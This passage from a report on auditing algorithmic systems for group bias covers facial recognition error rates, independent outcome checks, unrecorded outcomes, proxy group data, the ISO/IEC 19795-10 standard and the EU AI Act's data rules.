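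Conditions vary a lot even within one city. NPL tested the Corsight software on footage from 2022, and it recognized 93% of the people it should have at Piccadilly Circus on one July day and 84% at Oxford Circus on another. A nine-point drop could affect all groups equally or fall almost entirely on one, so each site needs its own breakdown by group.

Past failures are a good guide to which conditions to test. Ashby and colleagues trace the first false alert in Essex to a thumbnail uploaded to the watchlist. Another came from a file of only 1.9 kilobytes. A third involved a side view of a missing child and scored 75, so raising the threshold somewhat above 55 would not have prevented it. The force now rejects pictures in which the face is too small. An evaluator could also check whether some groups have worse pictures on the watchlist, since photographs of missing people often come from relatives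 rather than custody suites.

For deliberate attacks, the evaluator should search for the most damaging change separately for each group and report the share of correct answers it reverses. Nanda and colleagues measured a difference between groups in distance from the decision boundary, which an average over everyone would hide.

### 7. Check the target against an independent measure

None of the tests so far would have caught the health care algorithm that predicted cost, because they all accept the recorded outcome as the truth. The evaluator needs another measure, *N*, of what the system's users actually care about, and can then ask whether a given score means the same average *N* in every group:

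E[*N* | *S* = *s*, *a*] = E[*N* | *S* = *s*, *b*], for every score *s*

This resembles calibration, except that the independent measure replaces the recorded outcome. For the health algorithm, *N* was the number of chronic conditions, and the equation did not hold. For a tool that predicts re-arrest, *N* might come from surveys of crime victims, though these surveys describe offending in a population better than they describe one defendant. For an X-ray model, *N* might be the joint opinion of several specialists or the result of a later biopsy.

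The second measure must not have the same flaw as the first. A count of diagnosed conditions misses illness in people who seldom see a doctor, so it probably understates the needs of a group with less access to care. Blood tests given to everyone would be a better check. In a welfare office, a new investigation is independent only if the investigator doesn't know the system's score.

### 8. Monitor who is exposed and what happens to them

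Equal error rates can still produce unequal burdens if the system examines one group more often or if staff respond to its alerts differently. The chance that a person suffers a wrongful stop is

chance of a scan × false positive rate × chance that officers act on the false alert

Suppose that police scan members of group B twice as often as members of group A, and act on 90% of false alerts about group B but 60% of those about group A. If the software's false positive rate is the same for both groups, members of group B suffer 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 times as many wrongful stops. The South Wales figures on whom officers chose to photograph matter because an evaluator who tested only the software would find it fair.

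Essex Police now plans quarterly reviews of alerts, interventions and outcomes by age, gender and ethnicity. This is better than most buyers manage, but to calculate each group's alert rate, reviewers also need to know how many people from that group walked past the cameras.

It also takes years to see a pattern in rare errors. Even if police scanned two groups equally often and the software treated them equally, there would be a one in eight chance that all four of the false alerts in Essex fell on the same group. A controlled test is therefore the better way to measure false positives by group, and monitoring is more useful for finding out who gets scanned, stopped and arrested.

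### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Most organizations find out whether their system was right only for the people it flagged. Operators of a live facial recognition camera learn about false alerts because officers speak to the person flagged, but they don't learn about a wanted man the system missed. A fraud office investigates the applicants its model flags and never learns whether the others committed fraud.

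The gap in the records can hide a large difference between groups. In this hypothetical example, a fraud office also investigates a random tenth of the applicants its model did not flag.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Flagged correctly | 240 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| Checked at random | 460 | 460 |
| Fraud found in the random check | 5 | 16 |
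| Estimated fraud missed in total | 50 | 160 |
| Estimated false negative rate | 50 / 290 = 17% | 160 / 400 = 40% |

In the office's ordinary records, the two groups look the same because 60% of flags are correct in each. Only the random check shows that the model misses far more fraud in group B. The check also corrects the false positive rates and provides better training data for the next model, because past investigations depended on whom someone already suspected.

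This requires 920 investigations, nearly all of people who did nothing wrong. An office can reduce that burden with lighter checks, but a random sample of a few dozen people would include too few cases of fraud to compare the groups.

Essex Police used a cheaper method to look for people its cameras had missed. After a deployment in October 2024, staff replayed the footage against the same watchlist at a lower threshold of 40. The software alerted on nine people, including the five from the live deployment. Staff thought the other four also looked like people on the watchlist, but could not be certain. Repeating this for many deployments and breaking down the results by group would give a rough estimate of whether the software misses some groups more often than others, but it would leave out anyone who scored below 40.

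### Missing group data

An evaluator can't compare groups without knowing who is in them. Many companies don't record race or disability, some because they believe a system can't discriminate without data on a person's group.

A common substitute is to guess the group from a name, address or photograph. Wrong guesses usually make a system look fairer than it is, because they mix the groups together. Suppose the true error rates are 1% and 5% in two equally large groups, and the guess is wrong at random for 20% of each. The measured rates are then

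0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8% and 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%

The absolute gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.4, and the ratio from 5 to 2.3. If the guesses are wrong more often for the people the system also makes mistakes about, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

Privacy law is another obstacle, especially in Europe. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not included, so a company can usually compare men with women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups. Testing volunteers who state their own ethnicity and consent to the test, as in NPL's study, avoids much of this difficulty, but the volunteers may differ from the people the system will be used on.

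### What current rules require

For face recognition and other biometric systems, the most detailed instructions are in the standard 19795-10, which ISO/IEC (2024), the two main international standards bodies, published jointly. Under the standard, a tester must write a plan before the test that states:

- which groups and error rates the test will compare, and how it will measure the difference;
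- how large a difference is of interest;
- how many people the test needs and why;
- what risks of a false alarm and of a missed difference the tester accepts.

The last two items address the weakness in the rule about insignificant differences, because a tester who has to state the risk of missing a difference can't easily present a small test as reassuring. ISO/IEC also advise against guessing a person's group from the image the system will analyze. A distorted lens, for example, could affect both the guess and the match, creating a false link between them.

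The standard leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a gap is acceptable. It does not explain how to find the cause of a difference, and it excludes software that estimates age, gender or emotion. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Work on a new edition began in January 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

The EU's AI Act is binding and covers many more kinds of system, but it is less specific. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the current text of the rule on data, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be "sufficiently representative", including for the groups the system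 will be used on, and must reflect the place and setting of use as far as the system's purpose requires. Developers must also state what their data is supposed to measure, which is a good time to question a target such as cost.

Article 10 does not set a maximum gap, a minimum number of people or a fairness criterion. A developer could comply with its wording by examining the data carefully and still sell a system with unequal error rates, although other anti-discrimination laws would apply.

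In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the permission to process sensitive data to find and correct bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Article 10 had given this permission to developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to organizations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but does not require these newly included organizations to look for bias. The processing must still be strictly necessary, a condition that the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping during the negotiations, as National Law Review reported.

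The other conditions in Article 4a are also strict. Synthetic or anonymous data must be inadequate for the task, other parties may not access the sensitive data, and the organization must delete that data once it has corrected the bias. These rules protect the people in the records, but they could hinder later monitoring and outside audits. An independent auditor may have to work with totals instead of individual records, as the journalists did in Amsterdam.

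Developers can use the permission now, but they don't have to comply with Article 10 until December 2027 or August 2028. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before those dates and doesn't significantly change its design, the duties generally never apply to it. However, developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an older hiring model for years without anyone having examined its data for bias under Article 10.
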